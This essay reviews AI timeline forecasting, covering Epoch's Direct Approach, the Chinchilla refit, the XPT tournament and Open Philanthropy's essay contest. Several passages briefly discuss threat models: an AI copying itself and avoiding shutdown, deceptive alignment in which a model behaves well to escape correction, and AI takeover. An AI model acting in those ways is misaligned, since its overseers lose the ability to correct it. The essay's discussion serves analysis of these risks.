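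The compute estimate depends heavily on the length of text chosen. Required compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the number of tokens (the exponent is 1/α + 1/β), so doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90. Epoch based its range on the length of a scientific paper, which it put at 5,600 tokens on average, but widened the range to between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens after an internal poll. At 5,600 tokens the requirement is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and using the middle of the poll's range instead raises it by more than three and a half orders of magnitude.

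### The refitted law

Epoch's researchers later found that the Chinchilla constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published graph, then refitted the formula. The original constants implied that the best use of compute was about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the refitted constants gave about 20, which matches how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs.

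One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the cause was the fitting program, which had averaged errors instead of summing them and so stopped before reaching the best fit. The published constants were also rounded, but rounding explains only about a factor of two in the worked example.

| Illustrative calculation | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
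| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 7 | 11 |
| Tokens a judge 53 times slower needs | 380 | 600 |
| FLOP to reach 20,000 tokens | 8 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Training tokens for that run | 4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^16 |

The refit cuts the requirement by about 2.6 orders of magnitude, mostly because the loss falls faster with more data (β rises from 0.28 to 0.37). Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a similar effect in Epoch's code, where the refitted constants lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median date for transformative AI from 2054 to 2044. The code used different assumptions from the interactive model, so the size of the shift is more informative than the dates.

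*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the refit and finds that DeepMind's advice on dividing compute between model size and data is robust. This is reassuring for companies planning a training run, but the Direct Approach depends on a prediction of the absolute loss at enormous scale, which could be badly wrong even if the advice is right.

### An upper bound and its moving date

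The calculation gives an upper bound on the compute needed, because AI might do good science long before it could pass for a human scientist, or might transform the economy by some other route. The bound is "soft" because it holds only if the scaling law and the assumptions about judges are correct. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach "elegant" and urged the authors to state more clearly that they were making a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

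In July 2023, Epoch changed the interactive model to allow for this. It moved every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10^35 became about 10^32. Epoch thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if similar language models remained dominant. It also reduced the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, because developers had already trained models at that scale without producing transformative AI.

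The model then compares the requirement with projected effective compute, much as Bio Anchors does, and reports the probability that developers will have reached it by each year. Its default output moved substantially closer:

| Reading of the default model | Median | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as Hadshar reported | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Early 2024, as Convergence Analysis reported | 2033 | not given | 79% |
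| Epoch AI's current page | 2029 | 85% | 91% |

The first row comes from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which averages five runs because the simulations vary. Inputs from participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament moved the median to 2052 or 2065, depending on the group. The difference came mainly from slower growth in spending, followed by slower algorithmic progress. In October 2023, Epoch raised its own range for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. This probably explains much of the later shift towards earlier dates, though Epoch's change log doesn't separate the effects of each change.

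Epoch also changed how it displayed the results. Until January 2024, its graphs assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. If the raw probability of arrival by 2100 is 80%, the median under that assumption is the year when the raw probability reaches 40%. Dropping the assumption makes the displayed median later, so this change can't explain the move to 2029. Hadshar's figures already included a 20% chance that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

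Epoch warned against reading any of these dates as its authors' "all-things-considered views". Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives Barnett's own median in May 2023 as 2045. He allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong. He also lowered the chance of an early arrival because robotics had made little progress. He drew on the Direct Approach to estimate the compute required, centring his estimate on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

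A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* thought the compute requirement was still too high and that about four orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 would be enough. Barnett replied that, with better algorithms included, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth perhaps three orders of magnitude of effective compute. By that measure, his median was a little more than two such steps beyond GPT-4.

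### How far can the formula be trusted?

DeepMind fitted its scaling law to web pages, books, news and code, but scientific papers may be harder to learn. Barnett replied that other kinds of data also follow power laws, with different coefficients but similar exponents, so adding about two orders of magnitude to the estimate should correct for the difference. He still thought fewer than 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough.

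A flat correction of two orders of magnitude might cover different coefficients, but not even slightly different exponents. Epoch's model gives the exponents α and β standard deviations of 0.05. If both were lower by that amount and the other constants stayed the same, the worked example would need about 4 × 10^41 FLOP, nearly seven orders of magnitude more. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) finds that simple formulas can translate losses from one dataset to another, in some settings more accurately than extrapolating from a single dataset. A forecast of scientific ability could partly address this sensitivity to the exponents by using such a translation instead of a flat correction, if someone measured it on scientific text.

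The meaning of E is a more serious problem. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, and its constants imply an E of about 1.87, compared with DeepMind's 1.69. Different text can have different entropy, so the two values don't contradict each other. But refitting DeepMind's own data also raised E, to 1.82, and a fitted limit may include errors that these models would make at any size. Barnett accepted that E might stay above the true entropy because a model can read only a limited length of text at once. He saw no objection in principle as long as the range of possible models was broad enough.

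The method would fail if E were even 0.01 nats above the true entropy. An ideal judge would then need at most about 180 tokens on average to identify the AI, and the slower judge at most about 9,300, so no amount of compute could raise either number to 20,000 tokens. The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03 nats, which is too large to tell whether a gap of this size exists.

The estimate also relies on extrapolating far beyond the data. The original experiments that compared models at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 13 orders of magnitude below the worked example's answer. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that both the form of the law and its constants might be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the law on larger runs than those used to fit it. The law fits the full data well, but its predictions got worse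 as the gap between the fitting runs and the test runs widened, and the gap in the main test was only a factor of 50. This is good evidence against treating the 10^35 figure as precise, though it doesn't show whether the true requirement is higher or lower.

Epoch took the slowdown factor from an internal poll and called it "perhaps the most subjective" of its parameters. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. In the worked example, raising the factor from 10 to 290 lowers the compute requirement from about 5 × 10^39 FLOP to about 10^30 FLOP, a difference of almost ten orders of magnitude. When Convergence Analysis assumed that experts were only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, the model's median moved from 2033 to 2076.

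Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown instead of guessing it. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and accurate confidence. The slowdown would be calculated by comparing how much text they read with how much an ideal judge would need. Repeating the test on different kinds of text would show whether the slowdown is constant. Sempere doubted that it is, because people who learned that they updated too slowly could correct for it, and because they probably also make outright mistakes, such as taking evidence for a human author as evidence for a machine.

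Sempere also pointed out that an AI might write almost perfectly but occasionally produce an obvious giveaway. A judge reading the AI's text would notice words that no human would have written, but the loss could easily fail to reflect them because it measures how well the model predicts human text.

The slowdown also conflicts somewhat with the premise. If an AI fools an ideal judge, its text contains no detectable weakness. An expert who needs 53 times as much evidence might miss a faulty derivation, so fooling that expert is weaker proof of competence. Yet removing the slowdown raises the compute requirement to about 10^46 FLOP, because an ideal judge also notices harmless quirks such as how often the author uses commas. The slowdown is a single multiplier, so it can't separate the errors that matter in science from those that don't.

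### What changed with reasoning models

The Direct Approach assumes that AI becomes competent by predicting human text more accurately. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers or completed tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes training that combines improved internet text with paid expert demonstrations and environments built for practice. A model trained this way can get much better at mathematics without getting better at imitating mathematicians, and the Chinchilla law would not account for that improvement.

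Reasoning at run time creates a similar gap. The formula counts only training compute, but a reasoning model also uses extra compute on each answer and can correct mistakes before anyone reads the result. Its paper might convince an expert even if its loss on ordinary text were far above 0.0047 nats. This is consistent with an upper bound, and Barnett and Besiroglu had said that a route needing less compute than imitation might exist. But it makes the bound less useful for predicting a date, because Epoch chose its two-sevenths correction before anyone could see how much models would gain from reasoning.

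Later work measures ability more directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy from training compute without first calculating the loss, and found that this extrapolated better than the usual two-step method, in which errors compound. Their formula covers only the initial training on text. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores also reflects gains from reinforcement learning, because it rates finished models however developers trained them. But neither method has a natural threshold like the point at which a judge can no longer tell a model's output from a human's, so a forecaster must still decide what score would amount to doing an expert's job.

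## Did argument change forecasters' minds?

Every model described so far depends on its user's judgement about something, such as how much compute AGI needs or how much text a human judge must read, and careful people judge these things very differently. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested whether their views would converge if they had months to argue and could earn money by arguing well.

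The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, generalists named for answering short-term geopolitical questions accurately in earlier tournaments. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so that group can't have had only 80 members. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the forecasts don't reflect the excitement over ChatGPT that was at its height when the results were published.

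### Four months of paid argument

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups would argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, report that the participants wrote more than five million words along the way.

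Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by stating their honest probability.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't work for a question about 2100, because few people care about a small payment that far away. For long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts without reward, then were rewarded for correctly predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger's team had tried this on 1,500 members of the public with short-range questions. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no reward.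 The experiment supports the method for questions where superforecasters are known to be good, but it is still unclear whether their views about 2100 make a good target.

### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined, and Hadshar gives those for AI:

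| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI rows count only the 29 or 30 experts who specialised in AI. Experts didn't give higher numbers for every risk, since both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%. But both groups could consult the geological record for that question, so their agreement doesn't show which group is better at estimating a risk with no record.

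Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, about twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A common argument in the tournament was that killing everyone is very hard because millions of people live in remote places. More worried forecasters answered that an AI might invent new weapons or make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal.

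The groups were closer on when powerful AI would arrive. One question asked for the date of an "advanced AI" system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar compares the answers with those from a survey that participants filled in after the tournament:

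| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 (later survey) | 3.8% | 15% |

The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some people answered after trying ChatGPT. It defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or bring about a comparable transformation. TAI meant world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year.

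These timeline figures are less reliable than the risk figures. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. Another five gave a median of 25% for growth above 15% in some year before 2100, against 2.75% from superforecasters. Karger described growth as one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. Most of that gap disappeared in the later survey, where 23 AI experts answered the same question and gave a median of 5%, against 3% from superforecasters.

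The survey answers also contradict each other. The AI experts gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2070 and a 5% chance of growth above 15% by 2100. The survey defined TAI as exactly that growth, so the probability by 2100 should be at least as high as the probability by 2070. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8% for TAI by 2070 and 3% for the growth by 2100. Participants seem to have responded partly to the name of the event, much as researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave very different dates for two descriptions of full automation.

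Different timelines explain only a small part of the disagreement about risk. Among people who took the later survey, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and AI experts at 2%, a ninefold difference. When asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction at 1% and AI experts at 6%, still a sixfold difference.

### The same forecasters in Epoch's model

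Some XPT questions asked about quantities that Epoch's Direct Approach uses to date transformative AI. Hadshar entered the answers into the model and compared the results with what the participants had stated directly:

| Probability of TAI by 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's model with XPT inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer in the later survey | 3.75% | 16% |

The model's inputs were conservative. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6–11% a year and to be $35 million in 2024, although Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The model still gave a probability about fourteen times as high as the one the superforecasters stated.

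Part of the gap comes from definitions. Epoch's model estimates when AI will reach human level on a transformative task, whereas the survey required the economy to have taken off. But the survey's AGI question was closer to Epoch's definition, and superforecasters still gave only 13% and all experts 25%, far below the model's output. The rest of the gap probably reflects doubt about the model. Hadshar kept Epoch's estimate of the compute required, which XPT participants never endorsed, and several teams had written that larger training runs would not be enough without new breakthroughs. Cotra's Bio Anchors model, with superforecasters' inputs, gave about 35% by 2070. Participants could therefore agree with a modeller on every measurable trend and still reject the conclusion, so better data on those trends would probably not have persuaded them.

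### Why views stayed apart

At the start of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash", and that other events during those months could have caused the experts' shift. The change is also harder to interpret because about 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger thought the people who left would not have changed their minds much, but the tournament's results can't confirm this.

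Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence for four months should have moved towards each other, but people who look for support for what they already believe might not, especially on questions where they won't be proved wrong in their lifetime. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

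This evidence fits their account but also fits a more charitable one. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people could, without any bias, make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's opinions is a clearer failing, though it concerns judgment of people rather than of AI. The participants who best predicted others' views did give lower risks. Their median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' views.

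Participants mostly blamed the format. They argued in comment threads with about a dozen teammates, whom they knew mainly by anonymous usernames, and replies could take more than a week. One participant needed 90 minutes for a single initial forecast. A superforecaster who took AI risk seriously complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions when it should have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level. A participant sceptical of AI risk thought the worried side knew machine learning only superficially. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

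Critics also said that the mix of participants may have skewed the initial forecasts. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. A broader group of experts might have been less worried, although the most alarmed experts may have been too busy to join. Three superforecasters told Karger that they declined because they didn't think the risks were real, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than their peers. None of this explains why four months of argument changed people's minds so little, but it is a good reason not to treat 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general.

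How a question is framed can affect the answer far more than who answers it. In a separate survey, the public's median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The organisers then showed respondents a list of rare events with known odds, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million. In a follow-up with the rarest examples removed, several people chose the lowest number on the list, so they may have meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific probability.

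An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among experts, most of whom already had a view, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested either group. The public's answers fell by a factor of several hundred thousand, so an effect a thousand times weaker would still be as large as the disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

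### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a more structured debate, funded by Open Philanthropy. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the debate was not the reason for their change.

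Poor discussion is a less convincing explanation, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute had also hoped to find short-term "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a yes only a 1% chance, so they expected the question to raise their estimate by an average of about 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 percentage points. Across both groups, a top crux was expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

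The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

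Those dates rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. One commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't contain an example. Another agreed that this probably explained the difference, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. Both points have some merit, but the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views are the least likely to change them, so the result is weak evidence of how undecided people would respond.

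### Who was right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
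|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, expecting too much progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. So the experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a general expectation that technology moves fast, which happened to be right for AI.

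Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended existing trends, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. Forecasters who expect little change can score well overall on such questions even if they are wrong about AI, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the groups understood AI equally well.

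Accuracy also couldn't be used to decide whose view of the long-run risks to trust, because its correlation with beliefs about each risk was close to zero. Karger had expected something like this, since participants who disagreed most about AI risk had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts. If worried and unworried people make nearly the same predictions for 2024, the events of that year can't show which group is right.

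### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy, whose grants relied on its views about AI, offered money for essays that could change those views. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043, and on the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the first probability and from about 5% to 50% for the second.

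Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Chow and colleagues' essay on interest rates. According to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its write-up of the XPT, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

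Quintin Pope won the other with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Some researchers fear that AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow the methods that keep its goals safe, just as human abilities grew rapidly after a long period of slow evolution. Pope argued that humans advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on what they learned in a lifetime, which genes could not do, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove. The main weakness of his argument is that a sudden jump could have another cause, such as AI that automates AI research.

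David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* won a second prize of $37,500. It addressed the fear that an AI with the wrong goals would behave well in training only to avoid correction. Wheaton argued that a model would probably understand what its trainers want before it had long-term goals to protect, so training would steer it towards the intended goal first. But a model can understand a goal without adopting it. If trainers reward work that merely looks good, the model may learn to pursue their approval instead.

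Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which estimated fairly low risks based on how often comparable events had happened in the past. It is hard to choose which events count as comparable, because new technologies have rarely threatened humanity's survival, but the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The 22 participants in the institute's debate had disagreed in much the same way.

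In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which won a third prize of $25,000, Michael Cohen argued that an AI trained to imitate people would act roughly as people do, and so would be very unlikely to seize control of the world. Even if he is right, his argument covers fewer systems than it once did, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can teach models behaviour that no person demonstrated.

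Alex Bates won the remaining third prize for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which examined estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps towards catastrophe. Bates argued that uncertainty about each step makes a low-risk world much more likely than the usual single figure suggests. If four independent steps each have an equal chance of being 10% or 90% likely, the average risk is 0.5^4, or about 6%, but the median is 0.8%, because a few high-risk combinations raise the average. The objection is that someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average, which stays at 6% however the uncertainty is spread.

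Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Some readers took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI. The organisers replied that they had looked for the best challenges to their own views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical than they were. They also said the essays had not changed the judges' views very much.
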